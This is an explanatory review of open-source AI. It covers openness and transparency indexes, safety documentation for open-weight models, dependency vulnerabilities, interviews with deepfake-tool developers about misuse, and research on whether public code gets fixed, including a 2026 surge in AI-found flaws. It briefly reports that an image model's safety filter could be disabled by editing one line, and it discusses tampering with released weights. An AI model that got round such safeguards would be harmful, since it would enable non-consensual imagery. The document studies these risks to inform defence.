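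Few prominent models meet the definition. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of organizations that manage open-source software, list Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM as examples of open-source AI and Llama, Mixtral and Granite as non-compliant. In September 2026 Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the "data recipe" the definition asks for. Mozilla chose prominent releases, so the result doesn't describe open models in general. The report also prints the initiative's ten-point definition of open-source software next to the finding. Those points don't mention data, so it is unclear which standard the sixteen failed.

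### Fully published projects

Ben Goertzel tried full publication before the 2016 debate. In 2008 he and his colleagues launched OpenCog, an open-source project to build human-level AI. The system was mostly handwritten code, so publishing the code exposed most of it.

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted a public equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3. It published training text and code along with the weights of its language models. For Pythia, a family of models from 2023, it also published 154 snapshots from each training run. Researchers can use them to see roughly when a model developed a behavior and what text it was being trained on at the time.

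A few projects still work this way. *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), groups three of them with Pythia: OLMo from the nonprofit Ai2, SmolLM from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the community project Marin. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, because the company publishes much, but not all, of their data. Participants at a June 2026 workshop summarized in *Open source in the AI age* thought that truly open models remained few and were not yet among the most capable.

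Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, had open weights. Chinese developers built seven of the eight, and Lambert classes the main Chinese families, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, as weights-only. The OpenRouter figures leave out people who run models on their own machines or go directly to the developer. Meta also published weights for its Muse Spark model in October 2026, under a license with commercial restrictions.

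The models that outsiders can examine most fully are mostly not the most heavily used. A testing method developed on OLMo may also work on DeepSeek, but researchers cannot learn what is in DeepSeek's training data from a fault they find in OLMo's.

### Scores for openness and transparency

Mark Dingemanse and Andreas Liesenfeld, of Radboud University in the Netherlands, have tried to measure how much AI projects publish and document. They began in July 2023 with a table called Opening Up ChatGPT, which soon covered more than 50 models from over 25 providers (Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, 2025). Its successor, the European Open Source AI Index, has 14 criteria. Four cover data and weights, with separate entries for the base model and the finished version that people use. The rest cover training code, documentation of the code and hardware, scientific papers, standard summaries of the model and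 its data, licenses, and whether people can install the model or reach it online.

In July 2025 the European Open Source AI Index ranked OLMo first for openness among 99 popular text models. DeepSeek R1 was 46th, Alibaba's Qwen 54th and Meta's Llama 4 63rd. The index's team has also criticized companies for open-washing, which means presenting a product as more open than it is. In December 2025 the team judged that Mistral 3, a family of models from the French company Mistral, "fails to set a new standard for openness".

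A project can rank high even if important parts of it are private. Tülu, which Ai2 made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, came 16th, while Llama 3.1 came 67th. Ai2 published what it added, but Meta had done most of the training and kept its data private. Someone who finds a bias in Tülu can check whether Ai2's data caused it, but can't inspect the data Meta used.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures how much companies disclose about their main general-purpose models, whether or not anyone can download them. It covers 13 companies, and the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Stanford University (2025) reported that scores clustered around 75, 35 and 15, with IBM scoring highest. The companies disclosed the least about training data, the computing power used, and how people use the models after release.

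The fall from 58 to 40 overstates how much companies changed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original criteria and the first to score Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Meta, which was in both editions, fell from 60 to 31, but the criteria had changed for it too. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven companies submitted their own reports and the researchers prepared the other six. A company that doesn't submit a report may lose points for information it would have included in one.

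Openness and transparency can diverge a long way, as IBM's Granite models show.

| Model family | Open source under the 2024 definition? | Openness rank among 99 text models, July 2025 | Company's transparency score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo (Ai2) | Yes | 1st | Not scored |
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | Yes | 8th | Not scored |
| Granite (IBM) | No | 56th | Highest of the 13 companies |
| Llama (Meta) | No | 63rd (Llama 4) | 31 out of 100 |

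IBM discloses a lot about Granite, but people can download much less of what went into it than they can for OLMo. Disclosure helps a reviewer decide where to look, but the reviewer needs the material itself to confirm what the company disclosed. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, plots disclosure and availability separately in its openness index, which is more useful to a reviewer than a single combined score.

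### What developers write about risks and limits

On Hugging Face, a model's documentation is usually a model card, a page that explains how the developer trained the model, what it is for and where it fails. In the largest study of these cards, published in 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analyzed 32,111 of them. Developers filled in the section on training most often. They were least likely to fill in the section on environmental impact and the sections on limitations and evaluation, where a user would look for warnings. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found that adding them was moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. This suggests that some people read the cards when choosing a model, but it doesn't show that they check the model for faults.

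Casper and colleagues made a newer and much smaller count. They identified the ten organizations with the most downloads on Hugging Face among those that had released general-purpose models in 2025, and took the most downloaded model from each as of October 15. They then read the technical reports and model cards for any mention of five kinds of safeguard that are still relevant once the weights are public:

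- Six of the ten models' documents mentioned selecting training data for safety. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 gave it one to three sentences, gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano and Phi-4 a paragraph, and Granite 3.3 a section of its own.
- One model, gpt-oss, came with tests of what happens when somebody tampers with the weights. OpenAI published a separate paper on them.
- None of the documents mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or tracing copies afterwards.

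The documents for DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5, EXAONE-Deep and Llada-8B mentioned none of the five. Casper and colleagues also checked image and video models that people commonly use to make deepfakes. Among those models, only FLUX and Wan2.x had reports that mentioned choosing data for safety, in one to three sentences each.

A developer can take a precaution without writing about it, and Casper and colleagues say that "no mention" doesn't mean a safeguard is absent. Methods for resisting tampering may also be too immature for developers to use. The count also leaves out separate filtering models because users can disable them, though Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published such models.

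Even when developers mention a safeguard, they often give too little detail for others to judge it or learn from it. Several research groups have found that removing dangerous biological material from the training data greatly reduces what a model knows about the subject, but an attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Casper and colleagues suspect the result depends on how developers filter the data. They couldn't compare the cases precisely because model cards often don't state how much data the developer removed or how much computing power was used to find it.

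Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) cover more models and focus on testing in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review from the research institute RAND. They argue that developers mostly use evaluation methods designed for closed models, which don't account for the extra risks of publishing weights. They propose four approaches, which they call proportional evaluation, and looked for them in 37 families of open-weight models released from January 2025 to April 2026. One family satisfied all four, and most satisfied none.

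This result fits the earlier count, in which only one developer in ten reported testing tampered versions. The two findings aren't fully independent, since Stephen Casper is an author of both papers. Paskov and colleagues also applied their own standard, which was published after the models they reviewed, so the developers hadn't broken any promise to meet it. Still, few developers appear to test for misuse before release by checking what their models can do after someone has altered them.

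Documentation counts don't measure whether anyone read the documents or acted on them, and how closely a model is scrutinized may have little to do with how well it is documented. DeepSeek-R1's documents, for example, mentioned none of the five safeguards, but outside safety researchers studied the model because it was powerful and they could download it. A careful account of a model's limits can also go unread.

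Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise to leave good-faith safety researchers alone, and that some hinder testing with legal terms or technical obstacles. This affects the early steps of the review chain. A researcher who has the weights and finds a fault may still decide it is safer not to report it.

### Security policies in smaller projects

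For ordinary code, researchers can compare what a project's documents ask people to do with what they actually do, because sites such as GitHub keep a public record of bug reports and fixes. The most relevant document is the security policy, which explains how to report a vulnerability privately. If someone reports a vulnerability publicly instead, attackers can read about it before a fix exists. Most of this research covers open-source software in general, not AI specifically.

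GitHub introduced a standard file for security policies in May 2019, but a 2023 study found it in only 7 percent of the popular projects it examined, according to *An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects* (2025). In that paper, Kanaji, Reid and colleagues examined 521 public requests and comments about the file, from projects with at least 20 "stars", GitHub's equivalent of likes. Of these, 414 (79.5 percent) were requests to add the file. But 250 of those requests came through huntr.dev, a website that pays people for finding vulnerabilities in open-source software. Many of the requests therefore came from paid bug hunters who wanted somewhere to send reports, which gives some support to Ross Anderson's view that reviewers' motives matter.

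In *On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub*, Kancharoendee, Phichitphanphong and colleagues (2025) found a much higher rate of security policies, 45 percent (303 of 679), among projects that publish packages for Python, the main programming language of AI. Every project in the sample already had at least one published security advisory, a notice describing a vulnerability. Maintainers who have dealt with a vulnerability have more reason to write a policy, so the 45 percent is probably a poor guide to small projects that have never had a report.

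Almost all of the policies, 285 of the 302 that the researchers classified, directed people to a private channel such as email. Public reports fell after projects adopted a policy, but people still opened 787 security-related issues in public in 58 of the projects that had asked for private reports. About 44 percent of these came from people with no recorded connection to the project, who may never have seen the policy. Most of the rest came from members and previous contributors, who were more likely to have seen it. The researchers identified these issues by labels containing words such as "security" and "risk", so some may have been harmless suggestions. The count is still one of the few direct measurements of whether people follow a project's documentation.

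The researchers used an automated tool to check ten other security practices, and projects with a policy scored better on eight of them. This may be because careful maintainers write policies and follow other security practices too. If so, persuading a careless project to add a policy file wouldn't improve its security much.

Code projects have no standard file for statements about ethics and misuse. Kanaji and colleagues looked at six standard files that projects use to inform their communities, on security, contributing, governance, support, licensing and conduct. A code of conduct mostly governs how contributors treat each other, and a license can forbid some uses but doesn't usually explain the dangers. Developers who want to warn people about harmful uses have to do so on their own initiative, as the developers of one open-source deepfake tool did with a public ethics statement. Such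 statements are also hard to count, because a researcher can search thousands of projects for a file with a standard name but not for a warning that could be anywhere.

### Fixing borrowed code

Most AI programs rely on packages that other people wrote, and publishing a program's own code does little to make those packages safer. A vulnerability in a package can make every program that uses it vulnerable. Usually someone else has already found and fixed the vulnerability, so the project's maintainers only have to update to a newer version of the package. Updating packages is therefore a fairly easy test of the last steps in the review chain.

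Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, ran such a test on 52 open-source language-model projects. They started with models named in a review of 395 research papers and added popular ones such as Qwen and ChatGLM. They left out most models on Hugging Face because these had no accessible source code, which suggests that publishing weights without code is common. The projects were fairly well known, with a median of more than 5,000 stars on GitHub.

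Together the projects used 482 packages, for which the researchers collected 890 known vulnerabilities. Some projects included a file listing the packages to install, and about three quarters of those files named at least one vulnerable version. Anyone who installed the exact versions in such a file would have installed a known flaw. An attacker might not be able to exploit it, because the program may never run the faulty part of the package.

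The researchers then searched each project's history for pull requests, or proposed code changes, that addressed vulnerabilities and that maintainers had accepted. Only nine of the 52 projects (17.3 percent) had any.

This figure may be low partly because the search relied on words such as "security" and "attack", so it would miss a maintainer who updated a package without saying why. Many language-model projects also accompany a research paper, and their authors may never have planned to maintain the code after publishing it. But anyone who still downloads that code gets the old flaws. Thousands of people had starred these projects, yet most of the projects showed no sign of a security fix.

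Half of the vulnerabilities in the packages were publicly disclosed more than 56 months after the release of the first affected version, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages generally. Some of that difference could come from timing, since very old flaws had longer to surface before the later study. In either case, the source code was public the whole time, and reviewers took years to find and announce the typical flaw.

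The maintainers who responded were fairly quick. Of the accepted changes, 79 percent updated a package, and half of those updates came within 11 days of the release of a safe version. The fix was usually available and easy to apply, but most of the projects have no record of anyone applying it.

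## What the developers of an open-source deepfake tool said about misuse

The most detailed explanation of why developers act or fail to act on misuse comes from interviews in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022), a study of a hobbyist project that makes a free deepfake program. Deepfakes are videos in which one person's face replaces another's, and a 2019 count found that 96 percent of those online were pornography made without the subject's consent.

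The program began as code that an anonymous user posted on Reddit. The project's first leader copied the code to GitHub, and later leaders rewrote it. They also ran a chat server and a message board, where more than 500 users were often online at once. The researchers picked this project as an extreme case because it had taken a public ethical stand and its members were unusually willing to talk about ethics.

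David Gray Widder, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, interviewed eleven people and watched discussions on the project's chat server and GitHub. The interviewees were all men and included developers, moderators and users, some of whom made deepfakes for a living. A project leader helped write the recruitment message and posted it, so the sample probably leans toward people who accepted the project's rules. Widder and colleagues caution that what people say in interviews may be a poor guide to what they do, and that open-source communities differ too much to generalize from one. The researchers didn't measure how often anyone misused the program.

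### The license

The leaders mostly blamed the license for their lack of control. They had released the program under the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone run, study, change and share it, and requires published derivatives to carry the same terms. The license gives legal force to Freedom 0, the free-software principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose, and one leader said, "We can't do anything about that."

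But that leader had helped choose the license, and Widder and colleagues note that he didn't describe it as a choice he had made. By then the license was hard to change, because that would have required the consent of many anonymous past contributors. A moderator thought that giving up open source would "kill the project" by ending the free help it received. Another contributor said the only moral way to make the program closed-source was to rewrite it from scratch. The community had also never seriously considered licenses that don't protect Freedom 0, and GitHub's guide to choosing a license doesn't point to any.

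The license also restricted the project less than its leaders suggested. The project could include a filter, although the license lets other people remove it. Widder made a similar argument in *Episode 4* of the Open Source Initiative's podcast, saying that developers could build in restrictions without giving up open source.

A good argument for Freedom 0 is that restricting use requires somebody to decide which uses are acceptable. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how Hugging Face removed a model that apparently imitated the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. Hugging Face staff cited a ban on political use in the underlying software's license, although such a song would count as legitimate satire in many countries.

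Many AI developers have accepted that drawback. According to Gorwa and Veale, the share of model pages on Hugging Face with an OpenRAIL license, which prohibits listed harmful uses, rose from 0.54 percent in September 2022 to 9.81 percent four months later. Some developers may have inherited the license from a model they built on. The terms also may not prevent much misuse, since Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, consider them effectively unenforceable once the weights are public.

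### Filters and forks

The leaders had discussed a filter that would recognize and block pornography, and a watermark that would identify a video as a deepfake. Many participants saw "no point" in either, since anyone could edit the code to remove them. Some also thought it was wrong to force restrictions onto other people's computers. One participant disagreed, saying that people who want to make pornography mostly don't care how the program works and that a filter would stop a lot of them. Widder said on the Open Source Initiative's podcast that such a filter is a "speed bump", and that preventing even 10 percent of harmful uses would matter to the women affected.

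That figure was only an illustration, and a filter might achieve less, because one programmer can publish a copy without it. Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights Stability AI published in August 2022, came with a filter that users could disable by changing a line of code. Kamachee and colleagues found that the filter was not a substantial barrier. For version 2, Stability AI instead filtered adult images out of the training data, so users would have had to train the model to produce them. Civitai, a site where people share modified models, had about 49 sexual models for every 100 others among those based on version 1, and about 20 for every 100 among those based on version 2.

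Kamachee and colleagues warn that other changes to the model, or users' preferences, may explain part of that difference. The comparison still suggests that a restriction works better if removing it takes skill and computing power. A face-swapping project can't easily add such a restriction, because the user supplies the pornographic video and the program only changes the face.

One leader had a better objection to filters. He expected users to move to a fork with no filter, ethical guidelines or moderators, so the project would lose what influence it had. Stable Diffusion's history partly supports this. Users complained that version 2 was useless for sexual content, and Stability AI appears to have resumed training on such material for its next major model. But a rival face-swapping project without these rules already existed, so a fork might have offered people little that they couldn't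 already get.

For *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI. Some had started because running into a safety filter on a general-purpose tool made them curious.

### Inevitability and neutral tools

Many participants believed that deepfakes would keep improving whatever they did. One leader thought somebody had probably used the program to try to influence an election, and said that person would otherwise have used another app. This claim about marginal risk may well be true of a determined political group.

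The view that deepfakes are inevitable is hard to reconcile with the developers' pride in their work. One leader said he wanted to make an "impenetrable" field as accessible as possible, and a professional user doubted that any other open-source program could match one of the project's rivals. If programs differ that much in quality and ease of use, abandoning or neglecting one would put deepfakes out of some people's reach. Widder pointed out on the podcast that open-source projects are usually short of contributors, so a developer who quits may at least slow development.

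Kamachee and colleagues call the inevitability argument "cat-out-of-the-bag" and answer it with research on piracy. One study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, even though people could still find the material if they tried. Kamachee and colleagues expect small obstacles to work especially well against sexual deepfakes, because many people who make them are minors with little technical skill. The piracy result doesn't show how large the effect on deepfakes would be.

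Hibbard had hoped that well-meaning AI builders would outcompete malicious ones. Widder and colleagues cite his paper but report that some of the tool's developers saw precautions as futile because rivals existed.

Other participants said that the program was just a tool. One compared it to paint, saying that nobody blames the manufacturer for an offensive picture. Several compared it to Photoshop, though one of them conceded that face swapping has more potential to harm people. Widder replies that a tool's design makes some uses easy and others hard. Several developers accepted this when they argued that realistic deepfakes took too much effort for most people with bad intentions. Yet the project's leaders were working to make the results more realistic, so they were weakening a safeguard that their own community relied on.

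Some developers also argued that more deepfakes would teach the public to distrust video. That distrust might reduce the damage from fake news, but it would do little for a woman whose face somebody has put into pornography, because the video can humiliate her even if every viewer knows it is fake.

### Refusing to help

The project tried to discourage misuse. On its GitHub page, it endorsed using the tool for art, political commentary and learning about AI, and said it wouldn't support unethical uses. People on the chat server faced an immediate ban just for discussing sexual content. The leaders refused technical help to anyone making pornography of any kind, because they had no practical way to check whether the person shown had agreed. One leader called refusing support the "best" they could do. It didn't conflict with Freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose, because that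 freedom doesn't entitle users to the volunteers' time.

Refusing to help can stop only people who need help and admit what they need it for. Setting up the program took a fair amount of manual work, so many beginners probably did need help, but fewer will as the software gets easier to use. The same leader accepted that people making pornography wouldn't tell him. They can also learn elsewhere. Mink and colleagues found that skilled members of sexual-content communities teach newcomers.

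Mink and colleagues interviewed 28 people recruited from communities that ban sexual images of real people made without their consent. Three of them had made such images anyway, though the sample is too small and self-selected to estimate how common this is. Not all of the deepfake developers' own users agreed with the rule, and one participant thought it acceptable to make pornography of somebody without their consent as long as nobody else saw it.

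The project banned people for asking about pornography in the chat. One leader said that crash logs, the reports that help developers work out why a program failed, also sometimes revealed pornographic use. He tried not to read that part, but he still used the logs to fix the bugs those users had run into. He recognized that someone could argue he should ban them, but he found the reports useful and believed he couldn't stop people anyway.

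### Pressure from platforms

The project's ethical stand was partly a response to outside pressure. After the media linked the program to non-consensual pornography, Google removed the project from its search results, GitHub made people log in to see it, and Discord banned some of its members. A project leader said the public statements were a reaction to the delisting and blocking. He also worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from old discussions and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before lifting the login requirement.

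Platforms could do this because Freedom 0 gives people the right to run a program but doesn't require anyone to host or advertise it. Platforms also gave the project's leaders a reason to protect its name. One leader didn't think he would feel particularly bad about a misuse he had expected, but said it would bother him if the result went viral with his project's name attached.

The project's leaders resented the uneven pressure. A rival's GitHub page linked directly to a pornography site, apparently without facing the same restrictions. Widder and colleagues weren't sure that the project they studied had broken GitHub's rules. Ding and Suresh (2025) report in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that the creators of the face-swapping program DeepFaceLab also built the largest site for deepfake pornography. DeepFaceLab was still among the leading deepfake projects on GitHub in December 2025,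 according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026).

GitHub acted faster against DeepNude, a program that made clothed women appear naked in images. Gorwa and Veale write that its creator withdrew it in 2019 after an outcry, and that GitHub then disabled other people's copies. A platform can more easily justify removing a program with one obvious purpose than one that people can also use for political satire.

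Removal from one platform can also send people to another, as the deepfake developers predicted. In May 2025, Civitai banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies and new regulations. Kamachee and colleagues report that users then moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite that site's rules. But the news site 404 Media described Civitai's ban as a "major blow" to the trade in these models. A ban can make models harder for casual users to find even if committed users save copies.

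### Visible code and invisible use

Widder and colleagues conclude that open source provides strong accountability for implementation harm, because reviewers can find a fault, trace it to a contributor and fix it. As an example, they cite a participant who said that somebody had hidden a cryptocurrency miner (software that uses other people's computers to earn money) in a closed deepfake app built on the same original algorithm. The miner would have been harder to hide in public code. But this is one person's account, and it doesn't explain how the miner was found. Attackers also hide things in open projects, as the XZ case showed, so the interviews give only modest support to the claim that open source provides strong accountability for faults.

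The developers' accounts more strongly support the claim that publication doesn't produce the same accountability for harm from how the software is used. People run the program on their own machines, and the published code doesn't show what they make with it. One participant contrasted this with apps that process photos on a company's server, where the company can filter out nude pictures. Crash logs did reveal some misuse, but the leader who saw it could only have banned those users from the project's forums, and he chose not to.

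### Developers elsewhere

People who work for companies reason in much the same way, so open-source licensing can't be the whole explanation. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers, including seven contributors to six open-source projects. The engineers generally accepted that their systems could do harm, but thought preventing it was somebody else's job. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer had used it to produce gun barrels. A technical lead at a company with military clients was glad program managers dealt with the customers.

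Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to engineers building software from reusable parts, so each sees only one part. Engineers who worked closer to a finished product felt they had more control over its use. Both researchers also worked on the deepfake study, so their account is not fully independent confirmation.

Researchers disagree more than these interviews might suggest. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) cites a survey in which about half of language-processing researchers thought professionals should be responsible for misuse of a system they had released. Some developers warn about misuse in their documentation, but usually in only a few bullet points, according to *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024).

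Freedom 0 has carried over from software to AI. In *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) note that the Open Source Initiative's definition lets people use an AI system for any purpose without asking permission. Participants at their workshop, who came from universities, companies, government and nonprofits, disagreed over whether openness should come with conditions.

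## What vulnerability records show about public code

The deepfake developers offered one anecdote, about a hidden cryptocurrency miner, as evidence that public code makes faults easier to catch. Ordinary open-source software offers much better evidence. Many projects publish a history of every change to their code, which researchers can match with public vulnerability records to test Linus's law, Raymond's maxim about many eyeballs.

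### Developers, reviewers and vulnerable files

In 2009 Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams, of North Carolina State University, tested the law on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. If it held for developers, files that more people had worked on should have had fewer vulnerabilities. Instead, files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely as the rest to have a vulnerability, according to the abstract in the Rochester Institute of Technology's *Publications* list.

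In his 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, Meneely explained the method and repeated the test with updated records. He studied the 16 months before a release, when 557 developers changed 10,454 files. Developers had to patch about 3 percent of those files to fix vulnerabilities reported over the next five years. Of the files changed by nine or more developers, 44.4 percent were vulnerable, compared with 2.9 percent of the others. Only about 60 files had that many developers, though, and they made up less than a tenth of the vulnerable files.

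Meneely and Williams found the same pattern in two smaller projects, the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark. In all three projects, files that six or more developers had changed were at least four times as likely to be vulnerable as other files.

It would be a mistake to conclude that extra developers cause vulnerabilities. Busy files attract both contributors and mistakes. In the dissertation's Linux data, vulnerable files had gone through 14.2 changes on average and the other files 4.0. Suppose that each change has a 1 percent chance of introducing a vulnerability, whoever makes it. A file with 4 changes then has about a 4 percent chance of being vulnerable, and a file with 33 changes about a 28 percent chance. The second file will usually have had more developers as well, so they will look guilty even though the number of developers made no difference. (The 1 percent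 is made up.)

More searching also produces more recorded flaws. Meneely called files without a known vulnerability "neutral" because he couldn't tell whether they were secure or nobody had looked hard enough. He also counted people who changed a file, while Linus's law is mostly about people who use or read the program. A file's history doesn't record people who read it carefully and find nothing wrong.

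A 2014 study by Meneely and colleagues came closer by counting reviewers. They analyzed 159,254 code reviews in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and 667 vulnerabilities that the reviews had missed. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size, possibly because developers bring in more reviewers when a change looks risky. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously helped review security fixes. That experience seems to have helped, although this too is only a correlation.

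Experience may matter because vulnerabilities differ from ordinary bugs. Raymond's varied users will notice a crash, but most never try to abuse the program, as attackers do to find vulnerabilities. When Meneely and two colleagues compared 374,686 bugs in Chromium with 703 vulnerabilities, they found only a weak association. Relative to their size, the files with the most bugs were not the ones with the most vulnerabilities. So even if Linus's law is right about crashes, it could be a poor guide to security.

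Open projects also accept code from newcomers. Meneely's group traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to the changes that introduced them. A change was twice as likely to have introduced a vulnerability if its author was new to that code. Companies with closed code have new programmers too, so openness adds to this risk only if it brings in more people who don't know the code.

None of these studies compares public code with closed code. A small 2010 study, which Meneely also worked on, did examine both, using one open-source and one proprietary system for electronic health records. The researchers exploited a range of common vulnerabilities that the leading certification tests would have missed. One system of each kind is too few to conclude much about openness.

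### Whether flaws run out

Finding flaws makes software safer in the long run only if it leaves fewer flaws behind. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla doubted that it does. His data couldn't rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at the same rate for years, as they would if the supply were almost endless.

Ozment and Schechter replied in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They noted that Rescorla had found no convincing decline in the reporting rate for Windows NT 4.0 or Solaris 2.5.1, both closed systems, or for the open-source FreeBSD. The rate had fallen for open-source Red Hat Linux 6.2, but possibly for reasons unrelated to its quality. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD as a more favorable case because its developers have long made security a priority. If even OpenBSD showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either.

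"Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?" (2006) examined 15 versions of OpenBSD released over seven and a half years. It identified 140 vulnerabilities and traced by hand when each had entered the code. Of these, 87 were already there when the study period began. There was strong statistical evidence that reports of these older flaws became less frequent over time, but the decline was slow. Their median lifetime was at least 2.6 years, although the code and its full history were public and a security-minded team had already audited it.

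A falling rate of vulnerability reports can mean that fewer flaws remain or that fewer people are looking. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that they couldn't separate the two, because the reports don't record how many people searched, for how long or with what skill. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software and 21 for the web server Tomcat, and found that the number of people submitting security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. More people may produce more fixes, or more flaws may draw in more people. In either case, the number of fixes would be a poor measure of how many flaws remain.

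Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?* Both programs became less vulnerable with age, although newer developers didn't necessarily write more secure code. Vulnerabilities didn't last as long in Firefox, which the researchers thought might be due to its much larger developer community, its test versions and its mature bug-tracking system. That finding is about the best support for Linus's law in this literature. Yet Firefox had nearly ten times as many vulnerabilities for its size as OpenBSD. Firefox probably attracts more attackers and researchers because it handles hostile web pages, so the difference is weak evidence of which team was more careful.

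Flaws in public code usually go unnoticed for years. Nixon Peabody's *open source software development does not ensure quick security fixes* (2020), a law firm's summary of research by GitHub, put the average for open-source code at four years. The discovery of the XZ backdoor shows that outsiders can catch even a deliberate attack, but individual successes like this are a poor guide to how long a typical flaw goes unnoticed.

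### The surge of 2026

All of that research described human reviewers using fairly simple tools. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI had changed that in *SoK*, a review by researchers at the US standards agency and two universities. They found that by October 2025, AI agents had discovered, confirmed and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention. They then looked for the effects in 304,028 entries in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and in a sample of 1,417 privately reported cases.

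New CVE records rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. October 2026 had 16,949, nearly four times as many as January. The share rated high or critical in severity rose from 46 percent in 2025 to 56 percent from July to October 2026. This increase remained in comparisons of the same organizations and the same types of flaw, so a change in who assigned the ratings doesn't fully explain it.

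Severe bugs that had been in the code for at least ten years also surfaced 6 to 11 times as often per month in late 2026 as in 2025. This comparison covers only flaws whose age is known, which includes most of those in the Linux kernel but just 2 or 3 percent of the rest. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier work by Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues showing that flaws in open-source code can survive for years. The new records show that many serious flaws had survived a decade in public code, including code that experts had examined and automated tools had tested.

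AI's share of the surge is uncertain. Only 2,290 records from 2026 list an AI system as the finder, or 2.4 to 2.8 percent in each quarter. That is a minimum, because most records don't list any tool. Some practitioners think other causes contributed, and two thirds of the increase came from six of the organizations that issue the records. But the timing of the surge and the sudden appearance of old flaws are both consistent with AI being a cause.

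Vulnerability records were still rising in October. Some people expect the surge to end once AI has searched the existing code, but Lbath and colleagues saw no sign of that in the code whose age they could establish. Rescorla's question applies here too. If severe flaws are plentiful, attackers may still have enough to work with even after many have been found.

### More eyes, and whose they are

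Anderson doubted that volunteers would bother with the dull parts of Linux. AI makes this less of a problem, because someone can run an agent over a neglected driver even if the driver doesn't interest them. It also lets more people take part. The 2026 records credit 10,326 different finders, compared with 3,987 a year earlier, and 70 percent of the credits went to finders with no earlier credit. Something like the crowd Raymond imagined now exists, though many of its members may depend on the same few models. If those models miss the same kinds of flaw, 10,000 finders provide less variety than 10,000 independent reviewers would.

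It is less clear that publication is responsible. The number of records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, while the number from organizations that mainly handle other people's software rose 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues infer that the owners of code have gained the most from AI so far. Mozilla, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft each shipped many times more fixes after scanning their own code. Much of Microsoft's code is closed, so a company evidently doesn't have to publish its code to benefit from AI reviewers. This weakens the argument for publication that closed projects lack enough reviewers. It doesn't affect the separate argument about developers such as Volkswagen, who don't want anybody to find the problem.

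In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities in other people's software, almost always without human help. Through Project Glasswing, it limited the model to selected partners who would use it to secure important software. Independent firms later confirmed 90.6 percent of the 1,752 findings they assessed. The restriction gave defenders a little time. By October 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, open-weight models could also find and confirm flaws with expert-level accuracy.

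AI reviewers also changed the quality of reports, at first for the worse. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, could confirm only about 5 percent of the reports they received in 2025, and its lead maintainer complained of AI-generated "slop". By October 2026, he described a high volume of good reports, mostly about minor flaws. At wolfSSL, an encryption library, the confirmed share was 97 percent. False reports take up maintainers' time without hindering attackers, so a flood of them could make an open project less safe. The problem seems to have eased for projects that receive reports from the better AI systems.

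### Why most bulk reports remain unfixed

Once most reports are accurate, repair becomes the bottleneck. Whether anyone fixes a reported flaw seems to depend heavily on how it was reported. The figures in the table come from Lbath and colleagues.

| How reports reached the code's owners | Program | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing built into the project's own work | OSS-Fuzz (not AI), within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
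| Selected reports to outside maintainers | Google's Project Zero (not AI), 2019–2021 | 376 | 93% |
| Selected reports to outside maintainers | Google's Big Sleep | 87 | 94% |
| Selected reports to outside maintainers | FuzzingBrain | 62 | 58% |
| Bulk reports to outside maintainers | syzbot (not AI), 2019–2023, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
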